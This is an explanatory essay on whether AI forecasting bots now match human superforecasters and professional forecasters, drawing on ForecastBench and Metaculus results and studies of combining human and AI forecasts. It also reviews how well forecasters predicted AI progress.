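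Most questions in the IARPA tournament closed within a year, so its results provide little evidence about longer forecasts. In his earlier tournaments, Tetlock asked about events five years ahead. He found that hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

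## Are AI forecasters now as accurate as human crowds?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as a group of top human forecasters. The statistical rules that beat Tetlock's experts could only extrapolate from past numbers, but AI forecasters built on language models can also read the news and answer questions about one-off events. They overtook the general public before they caught up with the top forecasters. In ForecastBench's early rankings, only the superforecasters did better than the public's median forecast. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd place, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of 11 of its own analyses.

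### Why AI might forecast better than people

The strongest argument for AI forecasters is how much they can read. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. Preseen's system read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election, and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The same forecaster once thought people's judgement would keep them ahead of AI, but now suspects that people often use judgement because they have no time for a fuller analysis.

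AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on old questions, which they can't do with people who remember the outcomes. They give the bot only the news from before the event, compare its forecast with what happened, then change its instructions and rerun it.

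These backtests help developers improve a bot, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search may turn up an article written after the outcome was known. One team reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, but a critic found that the result did not hold on other questions. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest where the superforecasters' median scored 0.111, and its developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. Metaculus therefore gives more weight to live tests, in which nobody knows the answers yet.

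In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events like elections. They argue that such events are so hard to predict that trained people are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

The Brier score shows what such a limit would mean. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability p and a forecaster states f. The expected score is

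p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term on the right depends on the forecaster. If p is 80%, a perfect forecaster says 80% and has an expected score of 0.16, while one who says 75% has 0.1625. If human groups usually come that close, AI forecasters can barely improve on their scores.

But the limit depends on what evidence a forecaster can find. If a bot reads an obscure document that justifies a forecast of 95% instead of 80%, the unavoidable part of its score drops from 0.16 to about 0.05. AI could therefore become more accurate than people by reading more, even if people already make good use of what they read. Both views allow for AI to match human accuracy, so a tie does not show which view is right.

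### How a forecasting bot works

One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. To forecast this, a sophisticated bot first splits the question into smaller ones, such as how long companies usually take to prepare such a filing and whether OpenAI has hired banks. It then turns these into search queries, collects articles and data, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date.

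One or more language models then use this material to make separate forecasts. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots and tells them all to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. It also reminds them that good forecasters favour the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Each bot does this five times and combines the probabilities.

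More elaborate bots use models from several companies, since different models may make different mistakes. The developer of nostreambot added xAI's Grok for this reason, and the bot usually takes the median of its models' forecasts. Cassi AI's system instead has another language model examine the forecasters' reasoning and then produce a final probability. Many developers then correct the result for errors seen on earlier questions. In Metaculus's tests, such a correction lowered the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Some developers also cap their bots' forecasts so that a misread article can't lead to a badly wrong forecast of 99.9%.

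Until autumn 2025, the choice of model mattered most, and a simple bot with the latest model could finish near the top. The procedure around the model has since become more important. In that autumn's tournament, the five best bots with elaborate procedures beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the models. Winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. Search seems essential, because AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without it in a live test. Bots still make mistakes that few people would. Some treat an open question as already resolved, and one developer lost 80 points on a question by confusing its units.

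### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

About every two weeks, ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from databases (for example, whether a share price or an economic statistic will rise). For the market questions, entrants also see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due.

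ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of the 39 superforecasters who took part in July 2024. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led the best AI by about 0.02 on the Brier scale, and a straight-line projection gave November 2026 as the date of parity, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if two forecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time.

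A high p-value doesn't prove that the AI and human forecasters are equally accurate. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Those 57 questions also make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, with 521 forecasts on database questions making up the other half.

AI matched the superforecasters on database questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them in early results by July. Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers this more significant because market questions often require judgement about unusual events. In August the system had a Brier Index of 76.6% on market questions, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from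 it by early December.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

Metaculus's tests, now called FutureEval, compare a team of bots with ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy and clear explanations. In the *FutureEval Spring Results*, the two teams answered the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see what the professionals had said. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

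The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. An earlier question from Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals said 78%, because he had been to the previous two, and the bots said 20%. He did not attend, so the bots had given the actual outcome 80% and the professionals 22%. The bots therefore scored 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.22), or 129 points. If he had attended, they would have scored −136.

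The last two scores in the table come from the spring analysis and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The third column converts each score into how far the probability the bots gave to what happened typically fell short. The conversion is approximate because some questions asked for a number.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' shortfall | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
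| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the professionals. The improvement from −20.0 to −1.25 is far too large to be explained by a few lucky questions. The further change to −0.26 is not evidence of improvement by itself, since one question like the one about Musk can move a 99-question average by 1.3 points. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

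The bots' scores should settle around zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but keep rising if AI can find much more evidence than people do. Two seasons are too few to tell. The near-tie did come early compared with a February 2026 projection by Metaculus (2026) that AI models running on its standard instructions would pass the professionals in mid-2027. However, the bots in the team had better procedures than those models and also benefited from pooling.

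### Ten good bots or all 274?

The best ten bots nearly tied with the professionals in summer 2026, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, slightly worse than the best ten had done in mid-2024. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew to about 50 bots, and adding more after that made little difference.

This was a fair test of whether good bots can be picked in advance, because in spring Metaculus ranked the bots on 198 other questions before comparing them with the professionals. About 200 resolved questions were evidently enough to identify good bots, but not the best one.

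The test is less informative about team size because the full field included many weak bots, among them dozens that Metaculus runs on the same instructions to compare language models. By the shared-error formula, 274 bots as good as the best ten would do slightly better than ten. The large team was hurt by the poor quality of its extra members, which probably also added few new ideas because many bots rely on the same models and news searches. Nine of the top ten bot makers who answered a spring survey used the same model, GPT-5.4, for their final forecasts.

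### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest held three times a year, in which hundreds of people and a few bots compete individually. Its questions in summer 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Bots rose quickly through the rankings. The best one came 25th in the contest that ended in June 2025 and eighth in the next, and Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026, bots took first, second and fifth place.

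Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. This is some evidence against the view that expensive private data will give AI forecasters a lasting advantage.

The Cup is a weaker test than the matches against professionals. It has only about 50 or 60 questions, and Ben Wilson of Metaculus warned after the summer 2025 contest that most entrants were amateurs, some of whom answered only a few questions. In the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), he also points out that the scoring rewards entrants for answering more questions, which is easy for a bot. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more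 than three-quarters of the questions, so it did worse than most people who took the contest seriously.

Luck also affects the rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the top ten in spring 2026 with the standings partway through the summer contest and found that only two of the people and two of the bots were in the top ten again. With that much turnover, a single win is weak evidence of which forecaster is best, and the bots' steady rise over several contests is better evidence.

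### Do the bots copy the market?

Good Judgment's main complaint about ForecastBench's market questions is that a bot can do well by repeating the probability it sees. Its *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given. It also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did no better than the market and, according to its explanations, had relied heavily on market prices.

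Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. This is poor evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because it is only one event and everyone was nearly certain of the outcome.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions to see which forecasters improved on the market price. ForecastBench's simple bots had a Brier Index of 51.5% when they could not see the price, hardly better than always guessing 50%. They scored 68.1% when they could see it, but copying it exactly would have scored 70.9%, so the bots' own reasoning made their forecasts worse.

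Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh on the entries. Dominus says it uses the price that entrants saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have.

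The exceptions were Cassi's system, whose Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, whose score was 0.017 better. Each result is significant if tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled out both before Dominus began. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one explained a forecast by writing that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

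Copying the market price therefore explains the respectable scores of many ordinary bots, but not how the best one caught up. Cassi's system seems to add about as much information to the market price as the superforecasters do, though neither adds much. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the system relies on the price, because external entrants don't publish their instructions.

Betting is a harder test, because a bot that copies the market has no reason to trade. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price, and its $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but the biggest winners in any market are lucky as well as skilled.

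### Is it a fair contest?

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024. This objection grows stronger over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated those forecasts. The published figures can also mislead. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, even though their forecasts had not changed, because harder questions had entered the pool that sets the scale.

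Metaculus's matches answer much of this objection. The professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots, and could discuss them. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited those matches as a large win for people, which was true of the results published by then. The spring results, published in September, showed that people's lead had almost disappeared. Good Judgment could still object that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's own superforecasters, and that three days leave little time to update forecasts.

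A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench is unfair to AI because it compares one AI with the pooled forecast of a group. This is a good point about single models, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which already pools several.

People still lead in the Metaculus results when forecasters are compared as individuals rather than as teams. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals did better than every bot. In summer, the professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The ranking may overstate their individual skill, because each had seen the others' forecasts and so had some of the benefit of pooling.

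Many developers also enter many systems, so one may reach the top by luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster warns that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 independent entries each had a 5% chance of a misleadingly good score, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got it. Luck could explain Cassi's narrow lead on market questions, but it poorly explains the bots' results against the professionals, because Metaculus chose the bot team using separate questions.

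### Longer and less ordinary questions

All three tests are weighted towards questions that resolve soon and have plenty of data. Good Judgment notes that one of ForecastBench's market questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database can largely answer. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political risks with few precedents. ForecastBench also accepts only yes-or-no questions, while Metaculus uses other types too. In spring, the bots on Metaculus beat the professionals on numerical questions but lost on the other types, though the samples were small.

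Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But it reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, but even a correct conditional forecast might not reveal cause and effect. In the election example, a weak economy could both help the Democrats win and cause the crash.

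The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with an election. Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to forecasting the effects of real policies.

AI forecasts over several years remain almost untested, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over such periods. However, the results from Tetlock's five-year questions suggest that human forecasts that far ahead are poor.

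## When do people and AI together do better than either alone?

The best bots and the best human forecasters now score about the same, but they may still make different mistakes. For example, a person can miss an important document that a bot might find, and a bot can misunderstand the question. Supporters of mixed groups therefore expect people and AI to correct each other. People tend to share news sources, education and intuitions, so an AI may add something to a human crowd that another person would not. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found some support for this when they re-analysed six sets of human and machine decisions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. In five of the sets, people's decisions were more like one another's than like the machine's.

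One objection is that people will soon add only noise. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers a framework in which a person and an AI together beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. If an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person reviewing its answers corrects three of the ten mistakes, the pair does better only if the person changes at most two right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 99 right, the person can correct only one mistake, and introducing one would cancel that gain.

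### When a weaker forecaster still helps

Suppose an AI (A) and a group of people (B) forecast the same quantities, and each one's errors average to zero. The errors have standard deviations of σ_A and σ_B, which measure their typical size, and a correlation of ρ. If the organiser gives the people's forecast a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

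When w is very small, the terms in w² hardly matter, which leaves

σ_A² − 2wσ_A(σ_A − ρσ_B)

This is lower than the AI's own variance, σ_A², if σ_A is greater than ρσ_B. The people can therefore improve on the AI if

ρ < σ_A / σ_B

and the weight that reduces the variance most is

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

For example, suppose the AI's errors have a spread of 1, the people's have a spread of 1.25, and the correlation between them is 0.5. That correlation is below the limit of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the people can help. The best weight to give them is 0.375 / 1.3125, or about 0.29, which makes the error variance about 11% lower than the AI's alone, even though the people's variance is 56% higher than the AI's. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

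| People's error spread (AI's is 1) | Error correlation | Best weight for people | Change in variance, best weight | Change in variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −25% | −25% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.29 | −11% | −5% |
| 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.15 | −2% | +8% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | +14% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | −4% | +55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | +75% |

If two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts improves accuracy whenever their errors are less than perfectly correlated. Bots and professionals are nearly tied in 2026, so this is a good time to combine them. If AI becomes much more accurate than people, human forecasts will deserve weight only if their errors are very different from the AI's, and a plain average will be less accurate than the AI alone. The organiser also has to estimate the best weight from resolved questions, and a bad estimate can lose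 more accuracy than combining the forecasts gains.

Another reason gains in the Brier score usually look small is that both forecasters' scores include a part that even a perfect forecaster could not avoid. This shared part makes their measured errors highly correlated, and combining their forecasts cannot remove it.

### Averaging separate forecasts

In the simplest design, people and AI forecast separately and the organiser combines the results. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tried this before modern language models existed. One of its systems, SAGE, combined people's forecasts of world events with those of statistical models that extrapolate past figures. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAGE did better than its human-only baseline. This shows that the machine forecasts helped, but not whether the combination also did better than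 the models alone.

In 2025, Alur and colleagues tested whether averaging the AIA Forecaster's probabilities with prediction market prices gave better forecasts than either alone. On 322 markets, each forecast on five dates, the AI had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106, roughly 4% better than the market alone, even though the AI was the less accurate of the two. On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, the AI was more accurate than the market (0.075 against 0.097), and adding the market price made its score slightly worse (0.079). With so few questions, the researchers could not estimate the weights precisely.

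*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) reports a larger test, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four freely downloadable language models, from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families, forecast the same questions without internet search. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. If the square roots of these scores are treated as typical errors, such a model can still improve the existing forecast as long as the correlation between their errors is below about 0.89. The correlation was evidently below that, because a combination weighted by past performance scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the existing forecasts.

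The models helped least where many people had already forecast. Their average combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On the large prediction market Polymarket, the combination hardly improved the score. A busy market probably already reflects most of the information these models could add. When the models were given the existing forecast before making their own, the improvement they could add fell by about half.

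In this study, the AI was weaker than the people. The formula applies equally when the AI is stronger, but the result doesn't show that people's errors differ enough from a stronger AI's for people to improve its forecasts.

People and machines can also trade in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2023 experiment in which 97 researchers bet alongside trading programs on whether 30 findings from six fields would replicate. The programs had been trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets' forecasts were closer to the outcomes than those of the programs alone in four of the six fields, though in psychology the difference was negligible.

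In three fields, the organisers also ran markets with researchers only. Across those 15 studies, the final price missed the outcome by an average of 0.44 with researchers alone, 0.45 in the mixed markets and 0.48 with programs alone. Always guessing 50% would have missed by 0.50. The programs added little because they priced all 30 studies between 61% and 76%, which barely distinguished good findings from bad ones.

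### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Most people who use AI for a forecast ask a chatbot and then make up their own minds, rather than averaging forecasts. In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people, recruited online, forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. One group had an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that would not give forecasts.

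In the preregistered analysis, people using the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people using the bad one made errors 28% smaller. This is strange, because the bad assistant's own forecast of sea arrivals was almost six times the true figure. One question about Bitcoin mining had a large effect on the result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

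The assistant probably helped because many people had no idea what a plausible answer was, so almost any number it gave kept them from guessing wildly. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' average errors on some questions differed by a factor of up to 1,000. This is good evidence that a chatbot helps inexperienced forecasters with unfamiliar quantities. But the experiment had only six questions, and it did not test whether people with the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

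A pilot study in Berkeley made that comparison. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other 14 each had one of four language models, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro. Team members could confer, but each entered their own probabilities. The 30 questions came from Polymarket and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it.

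| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own first guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Nine people beat all four models, the best of which scored 0.046. Ming writes that this group matched or exceeded the market, although its average was slightly worse than the market's. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than the people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Most of them would have scored better by copying the model's answer exactly.

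Nobody assigned the successful nine their way of working, so their results don't show that other people would do better by copying it. They also scored much higher than the others on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. With nine people and 30 questions, luck may also have played a part. The nine who checked their own guesses did worse than if they had said 50% every time, and it is hard to believe that this habit generally does so much harm. Ming calls the results preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

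### Calling in a second person

Another design, the hybrid confirmation tree, has one person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, all independently. The final answer is right if both people would be right, or if exactly one of them would be and the AI is too:

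accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)m

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the rule is right 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 80.5% of the time. That beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. The rule needs 1.4 people per question on average, while the majority vote needs 2.4, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time. The two people can overturn the AI's answer only when both disagree with it. Two people of this skill who agree are right 84.5% of the time, so the rule improves on the AI only if the AI is less accurate than that.

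Berger and colleagues tested the rule on existing decisions about skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrests and world events. The forecasts covered 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the machine was a statistical model, and 422 from ForecastBench, where it was a language model from the benchmark's first round in 2024. In all six datasets, the rule was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. The rule is therefore most useful where a person has to approve every decision, as laws such as the European AI Act may require.

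The tiebreaker rule also seems to work better than showing people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten datasets, none of them about world events, and found the rule 4.45 points more accurate on average. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, seeing its advice led them to switch to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who didn't know about the disagreement sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, however, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. It did worse than advice with explanations in a test on fake hotel reviews, where people were hardly better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

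In both papers, the researchers combined answers that people had given in earlier studies. Real tiebreakers might behave differently, for instance if they knew they were settling a disagreement with a machine.

### Groups of doctors and models

Medical diagnosis is one of the clearest successes for mixed groups of people and AI. In 2025, Zöller and colleagues combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of patients described in writing, and reported in *PNAS* that mixed groups were the most accurate. Berger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people's decisions are more correlated with one another than with a machine's. Diagnosis also suits mixed groups because it has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, but doctors and models that misdiagnose a patient may each name a different disease, so a correct diagnosis shared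 by others stands out.

Combining people with an AI can help less when the AI is strong. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people corrected the AI less when it was much better than they were, so its few remaining errors were more likely to stand. They call this a "dominance trap". But some combinations still did better than either the people or the AI alone, even when people trusted the AI too much, because the two tended to be wrong about different patients.

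### The wider record

Results as good as those in diagnosis are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task, most of them with older forms of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

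In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

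The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against combinations, because the researchers identified that partner from each experiment's results, and it will sometimes have been the luckier one. The experiments had people and AI work together on a task, so they are better evidence about AI assistants than about averaging separate forecasts. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, so dividing the work may be more useful than having both do all of it.

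None of the forecasting experiments used a language model released in 2026.

| Combination | AI used | Better than the people? | Better than the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | Yes, than people with a weaker chatbot | Not tested |
| Replication markets | Trading programs (2023) | No, over the 15 shared studies | Yes, slightly |
| Confirmation tree on world events | Statistical model; language model (2024) | Yes | No |
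| AIA Forecaster with market prices | Language models (2025) | Yes | Only on the harder questions |
| Four models with existing forecasts | gpt-oss and Llama (2024–2025) | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Berkeley teams | Four models, the newest from late 2025 | Slightly, on average | No, on average |

Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test on 1,173 questions from 2026, with the same older models. The gain was about as large as before, but the range of uncertainty included zero. Cassi's system on ForecastBench is given human market prices and has improved on them, which suggests that a 2026 system can add to a human crowd's forecast. This result doesn't show that people can still add to the forecasts of the best 2026 systems, which is what the two sides disagree about.

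### When everyone asks the same model

AI advice can make the members of a crowd more accurate individually but make their average less accurate. Suppose 100 people make independent errors with a spread of 10, so that the error of their mean has a spread of 1. They then all consult the same AI, whose errors have a spread of 5, and move halfway to its answer. Each person's error is now half their original error plus half the AI's, so the typical individual error falls from 10 to √(5² + 2.5²), or about 5.6. But everyone now shares the AI's error, so averaging can't remove it, and the error of the mean rises from 1 to about 2.5.

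The same AI advice that worsens a diverse crowd's forecast could improve the forecast of a crowd that already shares a mistake. Suppose the individual errors still have a spread of 10, but include a part with a spread of 4 that everyone has in common. If the AI doesn't make the same mistake, its advice reduces the crowd's error from about 4.1 to 3.2.

Experiments differ on whether AI advice makes a crowd less accurate. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but could harm the wisdom of the crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues predicted the same harm in their experiment with GPT-4 Turbo but did not consistently find it. Their participants knew little about the questions and probably shared some large errors from the start, so the crowd had less accuracy for the advice to reduce.

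Medicine shows signs of convergence too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors' accuracy in diagnosing the rarest diseases varied widely when they worked alone, but converged to between 47% and 50% when they used the same AI. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that they made the same mistakes, but if they did, a patient who asked for a second opinion would often get the same wrong answer.

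Using several different models may reduce the problem. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 Metaculus questions to groups of three models, which forecast separately and then revised their forecasts after reading one another's reasoning. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same background information, the exchange improved their median forecast by about 4%, but it did not help groups made up of three copies of one model. The improvement is only weak evidence, because the researchers ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, but it is what one would expect if copies of a model add little to one another's reasoning.

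An organiser can also protect a crowd's diversity by collecting everyone's own forecast before they see any AI advice. They can then average those first forecasts, add the AI's as a separate forecast with its own weight, and check on resolved questions whether people's revised forecasts would have done better. Diversity is harder to protect when people have already consulted a chatbot, because most of the seemingly independent forecasts may then come from the same model.

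## How well have forecasters and experts predicted AI progress?

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Superforecasters, AI researchers and AI forecasters have all made this mistake. The main exception is forecasts of test scores about a year ahead, where people who follow AI closely have done fairly well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. Participants mainly forecast the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, but they also forecast nearer events so that the institute could check their accuracy without waiting decades.

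Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy on the questions that would resolve soonest. For the most distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

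By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
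| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had all been yes-or-no forecasts, the experts would have had an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Always guessing 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The experts did better on AI, but across all the resolved questions the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This may be because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected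 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' lead on the AI questions is therefore only modest evidence that they understood AI better.

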